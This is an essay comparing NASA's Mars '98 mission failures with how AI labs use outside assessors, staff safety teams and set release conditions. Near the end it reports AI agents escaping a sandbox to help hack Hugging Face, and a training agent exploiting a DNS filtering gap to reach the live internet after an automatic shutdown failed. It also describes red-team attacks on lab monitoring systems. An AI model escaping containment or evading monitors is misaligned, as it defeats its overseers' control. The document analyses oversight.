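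Personal ties are harder to remove. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges thought METR would have to step aside under the rules for accountants. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote. They address part of the criticism, because Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but they do not remove the personal ties.

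Few people understand these models, which makes independent review difficult. NASA had a similar problem, and its investigators often came from the organisations they were investigating. Strict independence rules could exclude many of the people best able to find a fault.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is different again, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire may still catch faults, as a good consultant to Mars '98 might have, but the public should not count its work as an outside check.

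A lab cannot choose its assessors if it lets anyone download its model. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But an assessor who has only the finished model cannot see how the company trained it or how the company monitors its own use of the model.

### Whether assessors examine the system or a description of it

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. An assessor has to work inside the company to examine these.

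METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. OpenAI's assessors have less access. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion but noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this.

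An assessment can still be useful when access is narrow. METR, for example, can set its own priorities when it looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, though OpenAI defined the area METR would search. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

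The history of Polar Lander is a reason to care about the kind of evidence reviewers see, as well as the amount. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. Reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, but they may be reassured, just as JPL's experts were, if the company is sincerely mistaken about how its safeguards work. Seeing private data and talking with staff reduces this risk but does not remove it.

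Assessors can also attack the safeguards. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system. In both cases, the testers had access to the working system and found weaknesses that the company had missed. These exercises are the nearest equivalent at AI labs to running the touchdown software with a false signal.

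### What assessors may publish

Assessors may see evidence that is never made public. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove information in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

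Even narrow redaction categories can cover much of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently had they seen it.

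METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* involved fewer important redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so a company that expected findings it disliked could have left quietly.

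OpenAI's terms restrict some evidence more tightly. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands a remark, but a private conversation might be where an assessor first hears about a problem that managers have overlooked. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

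The labs have serious reasons for these limits. Anthropic said that some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It explained its redactions in October as a way to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a commercial interest, but it could also be a safety concern if rivals are racing. Sharing secrets with an assessor also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a digital key to public models, although METR believed they had not reached sensitive information.

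Assessors, like labs, have secrets to protect. A lab that learned an assessor's test questions could train its model on them, and a good score would then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) proposes cryptographic and hardware-based methods to protect both sides.

### What happens to the findings

Assessors sometimes learn what a lab has done about their findings. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version, dated 11 February, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version dated 3 March. It published both reviews and explained the differences between them.

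METR went further in reviewing another Anthropic report from February, on the risk of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. It promised a further review if changes in the published version materially affected its opinion. In October 2025 METR also published its recommendations for OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and described how OpenAI followed up.

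This is close to what the Casani board wanted from R7, and better than Mars '98, where the original reviewers usually did not check the answers. But rewriting a risk report improves its argument and may not improve the safeguards it describes. An assessor who has found a weakness in a monitoring system needs to attack the system again after the repair.

The lab also keeps the final decision. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. METR could disagree openly, which the Mars '98 reviewers had no comparable way to do. But it published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, so any extra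 caution would have come late.

Transluce, an outside assessor of OpenAI, can take disputes over access or redactions beyond the managers it deals with to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee if necessary. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. People above the project team can therefore see what outsiders found, although they may lack the time or technical knowledge to judge whether a repair has worked.

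### Government testers and legal duties

Government institutes do not depend on the labs for money, and they may have classified knowledge about weapons that private assessors lack. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, and access to its internal safety monitors. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models at several stages of development.

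The companies described this as cooperation, and they helped decide what the public learned from it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

A law could require labs to use at least some outside assessors. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models included external evaluation, and the final code of July 2025 kept a version of it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. California's 2025 act requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply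 by disclosing that none did.

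## Staffing and experience

Mars '98 had too few people to check its work, engineers who worked very long hours, and newcomers in several important jobs. Investigators often grouped these problems as inadequate staffing, but they need different remedies. Overtime can make up missing hours, but it does not give an engineer a colleague who might notice a mistake. Hiring adds colleagues, but new staff may take years to gain the necessary experience.

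The three problems also appear separately in the eight investigations and studies that the Stephenson board compared for NASA. Three of the eight cited insufficient staffing, two cited poor training and one cited stress in the workforce. Six cited inadequate reviews. The staffing counts may be too low, because an investigator who finds a poor review may not ask whether the project had enough qualified people to hold a good one.

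### Too few people

JPL's project team of about ten people left much of the daily supervision of Mars '98 to Lockheed Martin's managers, but Lockheed Martin was short of people too. According to the Young team's full report to NASA, it missed its staffing targets early in the project, and the resulting schedule pressure led to inadequate analysis and testing.

Many key technical areas of Mars '98 had only one engineer each. The project risked losing its only expert in an area, but none of them left during development. In its report for JPL, the Casani board was more concerned that these engineers had nobody to discuss their work with. It called peers working together the "first and best line of defense against errors". For example, a second sensor specialist could have attended the line-by-line check of Polar Lander's software when the engineer responsible for the touchdown sensors missed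 it.

Staffing was also thin after launch. Before Climate Orbiter reached Mars, one navigator and the head of the navigation team handled its navigation. The operations project was flying three missions at the time, according to the Stephenson board's first report to NASA. The Young team counted four because it included Stardust, a comet mission. The team also noted that a damaged solar panel on Mars Global Surveyor had created unplanned work.

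After the orbiter's loss, JPL planned to have three navigators for Polar Lander and to staff navigation around the clock for a short period before the landing. Only two were in place in late October 1999, about six weeks before the lander arrived. Even with three, each would have to work 56 hours a week to keep one navigator on duty at all times. The Stephenson board doubted that three navigators could provide round-the-clock coverage and recommended finding backups in case one fell ill.

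### Too many hours

Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for extended periods, and a few people worked 80. Long hours can hide a staff shortage from a manager who counts only hours, because two engineers working 60 hours a week provide as many hours as three working 40. But the two are more likely to be tired, and they have one fewer colleague to question their decisions.

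The Casani board told JPL that the long hours and thin staffing had led to a breakdown in communication between groups and left people too little time to think about the unintended consequences of their daily decisions. The board judged the working conditions as a whole and did not compare mistakes by tired and rested engineers. The evidence that people worked too much is therefore stronger than the evidence that fatigue caused any particular fault.

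Other parts of NASA were under similar strain. Kennedy Space Center, which launched the space shuttle, had lost roughly 35 percent of its civil servants, according to Government Executive's *The Few, the Tired* (2001). "We haven't broken anything yet, but it's shaking on the table," said James Jennings, the center's deputy director. NASA's Integrated Action Team, which combined the investigators' recommendations into one plan, concluded that heavy workloads were the main cause of stress and could lead to safety errors. The team wanted senior managers to balance workloads, because teaching employees to cope with stress would not be enough.

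### Too little experience

Under FBC, JPL went from running one to four flight projects in a typical year to running 10 to 15. The Young team wrote in its summary report to NASA that this increase took about three years and that some of the laboratory's successful project managers retired during the same period. JPL therefore gave projects to managers whom the team considered competent but inexperienced.

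| Project | Project manager | Help from senior managers and specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Experienced | Good use of JPL's specialists | Success |
| Pathfinder | Experienced, with a young staff | Good use of specialists at JPL and elsewhere | Success |
| Deep Space 1 | Inexperienced | Senior JPL managers stepped in after early problems | Success |
| Mars '98 | Inexperienced | Little | Both spacecraft lost |
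| Deep Space 2 | Inexperienced | Uneven, and too little for such difficult technology | Both probes lost |

Deep Space 1 suggests that an inexperienced manager can succeed with enough support, and Pathfinder suggests that an inexperienced staff can succeed under an experienced manager. However, five projects are too few to show how much experience mattered by itself. Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder also had adequate margin, and Deep Space 1 was allowed to launch late and do less. The two failed projects had neither adequate margin nor permission to launch late and do less.

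The people who did the technical work also lacked experience. The orbiter's navigators had worked in navigation before but were new to this spacecraft. A different team had handled navigation during development. The operations navigators joined shortly before launch, after the main design reviews, and took no part in testing the ground software.

Some of the orbiter's developers were new as well, and the project had not given them experienced specialists as mentors. The Stephenson board told NASA that this inexperience was a key factor in the units error, and thought that proper training might have uncovered it.

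NASA as a whole was losing experienced people. Its civil service workforce fell from 24,900 in 1993 to just over 18,000 in 1999. Government Executive put the cut at 26 percent, and the Integrated Action Team put it at 24 percent. Most of those who left took early retirement or a payment to resign. Because they chose to go, NASA could not control which skills it lost, and it ran short of people in areas such as testing and contractor oversight. "We probably cut too tight," Goldin told a Senate subcommittee in March 2000.

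Later that year, Jorge Rivera, an engineer at Kennedy who worked on the shuttle's fuel tanks, was inspecting Discovery through binoculars on launch day when he saw a loose four-inch pin between the shuttle and its external tank. Controllers delayed the launch by a day to remove it. A week earlier, Rivera had spotted a bolt that might not have retracted properly when the shuttle separated from the tank. A less experienced engineer might have seen both but would have known less about what belonged there.

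### From oversight to insight

When NASA moved from oversight to insight, its engineers stopped checking contractors' work in detail and relied on the contractors to do most of the checking. The change had a reasonable purpose, because having two organisations check every task is expensive and the contractor's engineers usually know the hardware best.

Insight depends on the contractor checking its own work well and on the customer being able to recognise signs of trouble. Mars '98 was weak on both counts because Lockheed Martin had too few people to check its work well, and JPL's small team monitored the project from a distance with little help from the laboratory's specialists.

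JPL employed many of the country's leading experts in deep-space missions, and using them was a main reason for giving it these projects. But to save money, the managers of Mars '98 chose not to fully involve JPL's technical divisions in designing and developing the spacecraft. The Stephenson board reported that almost nobody at JPL outside the project felt responsible for the missions until the orbiter was lost. It thought specialists in propulsion, navigation, software and other areas could have found problems and alerted senior managers.

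The project could still have asked these specialists for help when problems arose, but it did not do so adequately. People who have not seen a particular kind of problem may not realise that they need an expert. Keeping the specialists at a distance saved money on checking, but it made the shortage of experience worse because the project also lost people who could have taught its newer staff.

Responsibility was also unclear. Board members repeatedly had to ask who was in charge of the orbiter's mission, and people hesitated over who the mission manager was. One person said the flight operations manager was acting as mission manager without officially having the job. With so few people watching the work, it was more important that each knew their responsibilities.

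The Integrated Action Team recommended that NASA decide how closely to watch each project based on the project's risks and the supplier's ability to deliver. By that standard, Mars '98 would have been a strong candidate for close attention because it had a demanding goal, little margin and an inexperienced manager.

### The dispute over downsizing

In 2001 NASA's Inspector General and its managers disagreed about whether FBC was to blame for the shortage of staff. The Inspector General found that NASA had not worked out how many people, or which skills, it needed to meet its goals, especially in the Mars programme. Government Executive reported that the managers strongly denied that FBC was responsible for "keeping the staffing low". They said downsizing combined with rising workloads had left NASA with the wrong mix of skills.

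The managers had a point about downsizing, which affected the whole agency, including work that had little to do with FBC. But FBC also contributed to the problem, because it was a major reason for the rising workload. A few months earlier, NASA's Integrated Action Team had attributed the tripling of programmes and projects to the emphasis on FBC. With 24 percent fewer civil servants, NASA had almost four times as many projects per employee. Each employee's workload clearly grew, but by less than that, because the projects were smaller and contractors did more of the work.

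The agency's figures are also an imperfect guide to Mars '98. JPL's staff work for Caltech and are not civil servants, so NASA's job cuts did not directly remove people from the project. According to the Casani board, JPL accepted a small team because it could not otherwise stay within the cost limit. This is good evidence that FBC's budget caps kept staffing low on this project, even if downsizing explains more of the shortage elsewhere at NASA.

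The NASA Office of Inspector General also told Congress that a failure to recruit, train and keep the right mix of skilled people was partly responsible for the orbiter's loss. In January 2001 the congressional audit office, GAO (2001), listed workforce management and the effective use of FBC among NASA's major challenges.

### Remedies for each shortage

To address the staff shortage, the Casani board recommended that no important activity depend on one person working without peers (R2). It also wanted JPL to set standards for how closely its specialists and line managers would be involved in projects, and to check that each project met those standards before it could proceed (R3). JPL would then have had to consider whether ten people were enough while it could still change the plan.

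The board's limit on overtime (R4) was weaker than it sounds. Its example would have required senior managers to approve work above 60 hours a week only if it lasted more than eight weeks. Much of the Mars '98 development staff worked 60 hours a week, which this limit would have allowed indefinitely. The board did give better reasons for limiting overtime, because it wanted JPL to consider the quality of the work and the safety of the hardware as well as employees' well-being. A related recommendation (R5) covered overtime by contractors.

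To address the lack of experience, the Stephenson board advised NASA to choose project managers who had worked on earlier missions and to give them experienced mentors, perhaps including recent retirees. NASA would certify managers mainly for having run projects successfully, not for coursework alone. Each project would also have a junior assistant manager who learned on the job. Without these posts, certification could have made the shortage worse, because people can gain the required experience only by working on projects.

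NASA's Integrated Action Team supported mentoring but agreed only to study certification. It estimated that people acquire about 90 percent of their project management competence on the job and the rest through training. It also wanted the law changed so that retired experts could return to help without losing income.

The Stephenson board suggested simple ways to detect a staffing shortage before it caused a failure. Project managers could count unfilled jobs and jobs held by people with too many other duties or too little expertise. They could also record how many days the project waited for people to become available. These figures separate a lack of people from a lack of experience, but they provide little information about fatigue.

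### Safety staff at AI labs

The best-known staffing figures for AI labs come from OpenAI and are now old. In July 2023 the company formed a team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments, so a team with enough people can still be short of resources.

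The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to the share OpenAI had promised. That August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on which jobs count as safety work.

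There appears to be no public count for 2025 or 2026 showing whether OpenAI rebuilt this capacity, or how its safety staff compares in size with those of other labs. A count would also have to be compared with the amount of work, because a safety team that doubles in size is more stretched if the lab releases three times as many models.

Information on working hours is just as limited. In June 2025 Wired reported that many OpenAI employees had been working about 80 hours a week, and that the company was largely closing for a week to let them rest. The report did not separate safety staff from other employees, so it is unknown whether the people who test models work the longest hours just before a release, when a tired tester could do the most harm.

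Labs could publish the measures the Stephenson board proposed without revealing anything about how their models work. A total headcount would be less informative to outsiders than the number of unfilled safety jobs, how long tests wait for staff, and how much experience the people who approve the tests have.

### AI that checks the labs' code

Labs also increasingly use AI to write their own code and to help check it. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using its model Claude in about 60 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate current use. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment keep much of the newer evidence from the public.

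An engineer who once read every line of code may now look at a summary, the test results and whatever an AI reviewer has flagged. This resembles NASA's move from oversight to insight in that the engineer, like JPL's small team, relies on checks done by someone or something else and has to know when to look more closely.

Unlike NASA, a lab may be increasing the amount of checking it does. An AI reviewer does not get tired and can read every change, including those people would not have had time for, so code that no person has read may still have been checked. AI review could ease the kind of shortages of people and hours that weakened Mars '98.

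AI reviewers are less certain to provide what the Casani board wanted from peers. Engineers help each other partly because they know different things. If one copy of a model writes a program and another copy reviews it, both may make the same wrong assumption. A different model, or a person who knows how the program will be used, may be more likely to notice the mistake.

Experience may be the hardest of the three to maintain. Some of the Anthropic employees worried they would lose the skills they needed to supervise Claude if they stopped using them. Some also said colleagues now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a more senior engineer. Claude may answer those questions well, but the senior engineer loses a chance to hear what newer staff are working on and to spot a misunderstanding.

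Whether a lab has moved too far towards insight depends on numbers that are mostly not public, such as the share of important code changes that a qualified person reads and how many serious faults the AI reviewers miss. The lab could measure missed faults by planting known ones in its code and counting how many its AI and human reviewers each find. METR ran a similar test from outside when it attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems.

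## The decision that a system is ready

Engineers can test a system, investigate its odd behaviour and ask outsiders to review it, but managers still have to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable and the system can go ahead. They never have complete evidence for this readiness decision, so even a careful one can turn out badly.

Managers can weigh a risk only if they have some idea of its size. If engineers estimate that a new engine has a 5 percent chance of failing, a manager can compare that with what the mission would achieve. If nobody has tested the engine in realistic conditions, the chance could be 5 percent or 50, and a manager who approves the launch is guessing. When JPL and NASA headquarters agreed to drop Deep Space 2's full impact test, they did not know how likely the probes were to fail.

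JPL's director, Edward Stone, seems to have known even less about the risks of Mars '98. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*, he said he had no inkling of a problem because the reviews "basically supported that we were meeting the challenge." If that is right, Stone approved of the project's progress without knowing how large the danger was, rather than considering the danger and accepting it.

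### The pull of the launch window

Mars launch windows last about a month and open about every 26 months. A project that finds a serious problem late in development can therefore delay its launch only by a few weeks or by more than two years. If it waits for the next window, NASA has to keep paying a team that knows the spacecraft, and scientists get their data later. The Mars programme also planned to send two missions in every window, so a late mission would probably have competed with the next pair for people and money.

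Suppose that waiting for the next launch window would have added $40 million to the $190 million that Mars '98 cost to develop, and that NASA valued a successful mission at the same amount, $190 million. Waiting would have paid off if it raised the chance of success by more than 40 ÷ 190, or about 21 percentage points. But a manager whose project has skipped important tests cannot tell whether two more years would add 5 points or 50. The cost of waiting is much easier to estimate, so it can dominate the discussion.

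The Young team gave managers a blunter rule in its summary report to NASA: "If not ready—do not launch." The team accepted that missing a launch window was serious, but considered launching unprepared worse. It also wanted senior managers to state the rule unambiguously. A project manager who stops a launch causes an immediate and visible delay, and may never be able to prove that the spacecraft would have failed. Few people will take that responsibility unless they are sure their superiors will support them.

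The rule works best when people know that something is missing. It could have stopped Deep Space 2, because managers had discussed the gaps in its testing, although holding back the probes might have meant sending the lander without them. It would probably not have stopped Polar Lander, because the project team had closed all its action items and believed the touchdown software had passed its tests. For the rule to work in a case like that, NASA would have needed to define "ready" as having completed specific tests, including a valid test of the legs, sensors and software together.

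NASA soon showed that it was able to skip a launch window. When it released the Young team's findings, it postponed the lander planned for 2001 until at least 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times, even though engineers had already corrected the touchdown software. A delay was easier to accept just after losing two spacecraft than it would have been in 1998, when Pathfinder's success was recent.

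### How Deep Space 1 got more time

Deep Space 1 lacked margin too, but NASA reduced its goals and delayed its launch. It was built to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine, which produces a small thrust for a very long time by accelerating charged particles. It launched in October 1998 and achieved all its objectives. The Young team thought the mission would have been too risky without the extra time and reduced goals.

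The project's managers described how this worked in Lehman, Livesay and colleagues (2000), *Experiences in managing a "faster, better, cheaper" deep space project*. After a year, they settled on a single page that separated the project's requirements from its goals. They had to meet the requirements, but had agreed with NASA that they could drop goals if development ran into trouble. They had therefore decided what they could drop before they came under pressure to cut testing.

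Even so, they were slow to use this freedom. Early in development, the project manager knew enough to drop or scale back two of the technologies, but put off the decision for six months, for political and other reasons. One of the two was Remote Agent, software that let the spacecraft plan some of its own actions. The project had no backup for Remote Agent, so when it ran into problems, the team had to rush to write replacement software. Remote Agent still flew as an experiment, and NASA named it Software of the Year for 1999.

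The launch slipped by three and a half months and the project overspent by 6 percent, or roughly $9 million on a $152 million mission. The immediate cause of the delay was a power supply that arrived 12 months late. Managers had watched the new technologies so closely that they paid less attention to standard parts like this one. Lehman and colleagues thought better early reviews would probably have caught the problem.

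Deep Space 1 is a weaker example of "do not launch" than the Young team's summary suggests. NASA initially asked for a high-risk project to force breakthroughs in technology, though the project team thought the risk was too high for its resources. New people later took over responsibility at NASA and became uneasy as the launch approached. They ordered more reviews, and the team reworked parts of the spacecraft, but NASA still launched it with a risk of failure above its own "comfort level". The mission succeeded, but that does not prove the decision was sound.

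But NASA knew much more about the risk it was taking on Deep Space 1 than on Mars '98. The project and its customer had argued about the risk for years, examined it again before launch and used the extra months to reduce it. Deep Space 1's main purpose was also to test technology, so it did not need to reach a particular planet, and a delay of a few months did not turn into one of more than two years.

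### Prudent risk and poor practice

The Young team accepted the risks of new technology and valuable science where the possible return justified them, but not the risk of departing from sound practice, which included:

- efficient, competent and independent reviews;
- enough checking to stop a single human mistake from ending the mission;
- clear responsibilities, and backup parts where they are worth having;
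- testing a system as it will fly.

If Deep Space 1's ion engine had worn out early, NASA would have learned something about ion engines that was hard to learn on the ground. But when a mission fails because engineers skipped a ground test, they learn at great expense something they could have found out cheaply.

The two kinds of risk are harder to separate in a real project. New technology often arrives late, which leaves engineers less time to test it. Deep Space 2's new radio was prudent to try, but it was late, and the team could not test it properly without missing the launch. A manager could accurately describe the decision to fly it as either bold use of new technology or incomplete testing.

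Because NASA had no written policy to settle such cases, a cautious manager and a bold one could make opposite decisions about the same missing test, and both could believe they were following faster, better, cheaper. The standard also changed over time, as the managers of Deep Space 1 discovered when NASA's view of their project changed. The Young team therefore wanted managers at project, programme and senior level all to assess and accept a mission's risks. This would not tell them how much risk to accept, but it would stop a project manager from deciding alone.

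### Making readiness measurable

The Stephenson board looked for ways to notice a project's rising risk well before launch. Six of the eight investigations and studies it compared had found poor risk management. In its second report for NASA, the board recommended three changes to how projects set and track their goals.

A project would agree on a short set of success criteria at the start and freeze them. For a lander, these might include reaching the surface safely and returning a minimum set of measurements. Without them, a team that runs short of money can lower its standards a little at a time, without anyone deciding that the mission is no longer worth flying. The project would also estimate what success would cost without considering any cost cap NASA had already chosen. Once NASA had picked a contractor, the project would review its cost, schedule, content and risk again before making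 them official.

The board also wanted managers to treat risk as a "fourth dimension" beside cost, schedule and content. Projects already used a method called earned value to compare finished work with planned work, and the board wanted something similar for risk. Each risk would have an owner, the project would estimate its size, and managers would go through the whole list at every major review. If a team had planned to resolve ten risks before its detailed design review and had resolved only six, senior managers would see the shortfall while they could still act on it.

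Tracking risk this way would have given Polar Lander's managers a figure for risk to consider alongside the lander's mass. But the touchdown fault would still have been missing from the list of risks unless somebody had thought of it, and the figures would have been useful only if the estimates behind them were roughly right.

The board treated cancellation as a last resort. If a project's resources no longer matched its criteria, NASA would first try to find more money or reduce the criteria. If it could find no money and reducing the criteria would make the mission not worth flying, it would consider cancelling. The possibility of cancellation may tempt managers to hide problems, but without it a project has to continue even when testing is the only thing left to cut.

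Congress was not certain to provide more money. The Los Angeles Times reported that Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the House subcommittee on space, called more funding "the easy way out". Edward Weiler of NASA thought the missions might have succeeded "if we were a little less cheap".

### Release conditions in AI safety frameworks

AI labs have tried to write down in advance what they must do before they release a model, in published policies called safety frameworks. The lab chooses a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has.

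Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023. Sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and 12 had published one by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies differ a good deal. xAI's, for example, relied heavily on benchmark scores, while most others relied less on fixed numbers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee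 oversees them.

This is more than Mars '98 had, because it names the people who decide and sets a condition they must consider. But the word "sufficiently" leaves them much of the judgement that NASA left to its project managers. OpenAI's earlier framework stated more plainly when development would stop. As OpenAI (2025) described it, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below. Both versions depend on how OpenAI assesses its own safeguards.

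Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar stopping rule, under which the company promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced this rule with a policy that separates the steps it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The new policy also commits it to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that stopping alone would do little for safety if less careful developers carried on, but the change removed the part of its policy closest to "do not launch".

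The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety argument before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level". For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends the review to large-scale use inside the company.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
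|---|---|---|---|
| Main condition | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Regular public reports on risks and safeguards | Review of the safety argument before release at a critical capability level |
| If other developers do less | May adjust its requirements, on certain conditions | Separates its own commitments from those it recommends for the industry | Treats some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole |

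Laws have made the frameworks somewhat more binding. California's 2025 act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the California act and the EU's code of practice, and said in the announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. A company can break a promise more easily than a legal duty, but it can still rewrite its policy if the law only requires it to follow that policy.

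### When a rival releases first

All three companies allow for the possibility that others will be less careful, OpenAI most explicitly. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

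OpenAI can reasonably defend such a clause. If a rival has already released a model that helps people attack computer networks, OpenAI prevents little harm by holding back a similar one, and may lose customers to the company with weaker safeguards. But if several labs have a clause like this, one careless release can give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards. Each could stay slightly more protective than the least careful lab, but that lab would still set the standard for the rest. The labs would also be deciding whether to relax their safeguards when they had the most to gain commercially from doing so.

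Critics raised this concern when OpenAI added the clause. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) linked the change to growing competition and complaints that OpenAI was already lowering its standards to release models faster. A week earlier, 12 former employees had argued in a court filing that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. OpenAI in effect answered the concern with the clause's conditions, which it presented as evidence that it would not adjust its safety requirements lightly.

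JPL's managers also feared losing work to rivals, but no competitor could make them launch an unfinished spacecraft by launching one first.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its most important work. The first pause followed an attack in July, when thousands of its AI agents escaped a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off, and hundreds of them helped hack Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and shut the agents down. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

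On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding results that score well. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses and monitor more of its work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that the company was also rewriting its safety rules.

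OpenAI estimated that the monitoring in its new controls used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the computing it monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its systems detecting worrying behaviour. Staff were expected to stop the activity if the alert concerned a critical security boundary and they could not show within another 30 minutes that it was false.

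On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The new controls failed on 20 September. An agent training on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring detected the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If OpenAI classed the alert as its highest priority,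 staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner under the August rules.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might reach Critical | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September |
| What OpenAI stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models |
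| What it did before restarting | Strengthened and attacked its research environments, and extended monitoring | Undertook to confirm that the gap was closed and attack the system again |

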